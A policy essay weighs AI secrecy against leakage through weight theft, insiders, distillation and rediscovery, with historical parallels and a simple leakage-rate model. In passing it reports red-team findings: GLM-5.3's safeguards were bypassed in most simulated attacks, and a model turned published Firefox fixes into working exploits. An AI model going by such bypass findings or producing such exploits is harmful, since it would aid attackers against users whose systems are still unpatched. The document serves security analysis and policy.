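Secrecy may be worthwhile even if it deprives a country of useful inventions, provided it keeps a dangerous capability from spreading for long enough. A capability can spread in four ways. A thief can copy a model's weights. An insider can hand them over or explain how the developer trained the model. A customer of a hosted model can collect its answers and train a copy on them. Another developer can reach the same capability through its own research.

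Classification and purchase work much better against some of these routes than others.

| Route | What classification can do | What a purchase can do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Require guarded buildings, isolated computers and cleared staff | Reduce the number of copies, if the developer really deletes its own |
| Disclosure by insiders | Add prison sentences to ordinary confidentiality agreements | Pay for silence, but only from people who sign |
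| Distillation | Close the service to the public; answers already collected are lost | The same, if the state withdraws the model |
| Independent rediscovery | Slow it at home by hiding methods; do little abroad | Nothing, and unmet demand may speed it up |

### How long earlier secrets lasted

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium design. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy on August 29, 1949, weeks after US intelligence had judged that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two. Much of the four years went into finding uranium and building reactors, which the Soviets still had to do even with the stolen design.

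Fuchs had a security clearance and worked under a rule that nobody should receive secret information they didn't need for their own task. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces this rule to civilian science administrators in 1940. It did little to limit what Fuchs learned, because his task was designing the bomb. Secrecy also slowed the Americans down. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, failed to circulate an early draft of a 1941 British report on whether a bomb was feasible. Quist thinks that this and Gregory Breit's secretiveness about his colleagues' research probably delayed the American bomb significantly.

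In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to see whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear bomb. It hired young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and allowed them to use only public information. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. They had no plutonium and built nothing, so the experiment suggests that controlling nuclear material had become a stronger barrier than keeping designs secret.

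British intelligence lost its lead in cryptography without any known leak. In 1970 James Ellis, of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea in 1976, with a method much like Williamson's. The next year three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ kept its earlier work secret until 1997.

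Gross found that wartime secrecy orders kept new technical terms out of public view, but this does not show that the orders kept other people from making the same discoveries. GCHQ's cryptography files also stayed secret while other people worked out what was in them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

For AI, the best available measure of leakage is how long an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model with the same score on a combined index first became publicly available. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, because the gap grows by a day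 every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

Other measures give a longer lag. In May, the research group Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task a model can finish.

In hacking, the gap may be wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its October estimate on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) has since found that the two models perform about equally well on three simulated networks. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's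 weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

These figures may understate how far behind open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

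But a developer can lose exclusive control of a capability long before anyone publishes weights, because its closed competitors are usually closer behind than open-weight developers. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen.

Mythos Preview is the nearest thing to a test of secrecy for a dangerous model, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 is similarly good at building complete attacks without human help. Z.ai published the model's weights in August, less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's index also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model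 for hacking.

Copies are also getting cheaper to use. AISI compared two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. These are advertised prices for running the models and don't show what the models cost to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained an earlier model for $5.6 million, but US agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out the value of data taken from American models.

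### What distillation has taken

US officials and companies have published much more evidence of distillation than of stolen weights. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was doing this, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

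Anthropic later told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, the number of queries attributed to Alibaba had reached 151 million (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*).

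That month three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it had significantly shortened their development times. They say Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 went on sale in June, and Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by the end of July.

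It is unclear how much of the catching up this explains. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, says the accusations are meant to hold China back and that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

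Sources also disagree about how good the copies are. A White House memo in April said they do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking abilities of GLM-5.1. In later tests by the British and US governments, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if American developers blocked the most dangerous answers, because the copy could not then be trained on them.

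A developer can slow distillation without closing its service. The US agencies advise companies to share information about suspicious customers, subtly degrade the answers to suspected distillers, and watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. But Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so banning accounts one by one achieves little. Closing the service would stop further copying of the developer's model, but competitors could still distill other models, as they may have done while Mythos Preview was restricted.

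### Guarding the weights

Protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service is much harder than protecting them from ordinary criminals. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes five levels of security for AI models, defined by researchers at RAND. The first stops amateur hackers, and the fifth is meant to stop the most capable state agencies, which can spend years on one operation, recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery and study a building's electrical emissions. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while ensuring that nobody could extract its weights. Researchers had already extracted parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

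A state could protect a shelved model better than one that serves customers. It could keep the weights on computers with no outside connection and require two people to approve any access, a rule the NSA adopted for sensitive data after Edward Snowden's leaks. Requiring security clearances would be more disruptive. By one count, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, and many might not pass a background check. Nevo replies that most of a developer's staff don't need direct access to the weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups.

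Rules that cover only the weights leave out the training methods, which many more employees know. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government should treat AI companies' security as a national responsibility instead of leaving it to each business. It could do so without classifying or buying any model.

### A simple model of leakage

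Suppose each route has a constant yearly leakage rate. A theft rate of 0.2, for example, means that theft alone would be expected to end the secret after five years. If the routes are independent, their rates add up:

Expected period of exclusive control = 1 ÷ (theft + insiders + distillation + rediscovery)

The rates in the table are invented. The total in the first row gives a lag of four months, to match Epoch AI's average, but the split between the four routes is a guess. The last two rows describe a technology like the early atomic bomb, which has no customers who could distill it and is slow to rediscover.

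| Case | Theft | Insiders | Distillation | Rediscovery | Total | Expected control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model, no new controls | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4 months |
| AI model, no theft | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.3 months |
| AI model, rediscovery only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6 months |
| AI model, half the rediscovery | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6 months |
| Slow to rediscover, no new controls | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 years |
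| Slow to rediscover, no theft | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 years |

Perfect protection against theft would keep the AI model secret for about nine days longer and the slow technology for two and a half years longer, even though the theft rate is the same in both cases. When competitors are likely to find the capability within months, they will usually get there before a thief does. Even stopping all theft, insider leaks and distillation would add only two months for the AI model, the same as halving the rate of rediscovery.

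The model is too simple in several ways. Real rediscovery rates probably start low and rise as chips get cheaper and competitors learn that the capability is possible. The routes also affect one another, since stolen notes can speed up a rival's research. And the model counts a leak to one careful competitor the same as publication to the world, which is far more dangerous. If no competitor were close, theft would matter much more, as in the last two rows. A state might therefore have good reason to guard an unusual breakthrough heavily, but little reason to keep an AI model secret when several companies are about to match it.

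### How much time a review takes

If the yearly rates at which a secret could get out stay constant and add up to a total rate, the chance that it survives for t years is e^(−total × t). For the AI model with no new controls, the secret has about a 78 percent chance of lasting 30 days, 48 percent of lasting 90 days, and 22 percent of lasting six months.

Officials can test a model within this time. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, finished its assessment of Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the weights came out. A 30-day deadline is therefore realistic for the technical work, but the legal process is harder to fit in. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, by which time an ability like the one in the first row would probably have leaked. A state that wanted to act would need a short-term order at once,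 followed by a quick review of whether to keep it.

The lag should also affect what officials decide. If a closed competitor already has the same ability, an order against one developer mainly takes away its customers. Before extending an order, reviewers could check for this by testing other companies' models or asking those companies in confidence what they have found.

### What a few months can achieve

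A short delay can still prevent a lot of harm if defenders use it. Trusted users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar open-weight models arrived, according to Fasano and colleagues. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. If Larkfield's model stayed private for four months, hospitals and power companies could use that time to repair their systems.

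But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the repair. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 access to security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet delivered to users. With $1,000 of computing, the model turned them into an attack that worked against six recent versions of Firefox and could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a web page. Software makers would therefore have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, or each repair could help attackers.

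A columnist in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on making systems harder to attack. The recent lags support that prediction for the long run. But stronger defenses take time to build, and delaying the spread of a dangerous capability provides some of that time, so the two policies work better together. Delay is least useful where defenses take years. Replacing vulnerable encryption will continue into the 2030s in some government systems, and a vaccine against a new virus might arrive long after the capability stopped being secret. AISI also warns that its results on hacking don't show how quickly other abilities spread.

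### When another country publishes

An American secrecy order doesn't bind developers in China. In August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it improved its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to bypass those safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attacks. Any American order that kept Mythos Preview secret would have lost most of its use on the day Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

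The same thing can happen within one country. When a judge stopped *The Progressive* from publishing its hydrogen bomb article, a newspaper printed the same facts. The government could have sued the newspaper, but a foreign developer is beyond the reach of American courts.

Export controls can't recall published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still reduce the danger if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the most obvious one, because a state or company needs many of them to run thousands of copies of a model at once, train it further, or build its successor. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too, so limits on chips could slow the next leak. Governments could also restrict large rentals of cloud computing and exports of unpublished methods.

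Chip controls would do little against a small group of criminals. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can rent that much computing power, and no export office could detect the rental.

An agreement between states could slow publication abroad, which domestic secrecy and purchase can't do. The United States and China might agree on a short list of dangerous abilities, test for them before publishing weights, and wait a fixed number of months while software makers in both countries repaired the flaws. In the table, halving the rate of rediscovery extends exclusive control from four months to six. An agreement could improve public safety more than this extension suggests, because even if both countries had the ability, neither would release it to the public.

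China would want something in return for agreeing to a waiting period, because its companies lead in open-weight models and would lose more from a delay than American companies that already keep their weights private. Early access to security fixes might be a fair exchange, since attackers could use the same models against Chinese hospitals and banks. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that at least one Chinese developer already sees a reason to wait.

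Each side would also need to check that the other was complying. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors account for nuclear material because they can't measure what scientists know. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to inspect large data centers and record which models are trained there. That could work while dangerous models take thousands of chips to train. As that number falls, more developers could train such a model in data centers too small to inspect, including some developers in countries that never signed the agreement.
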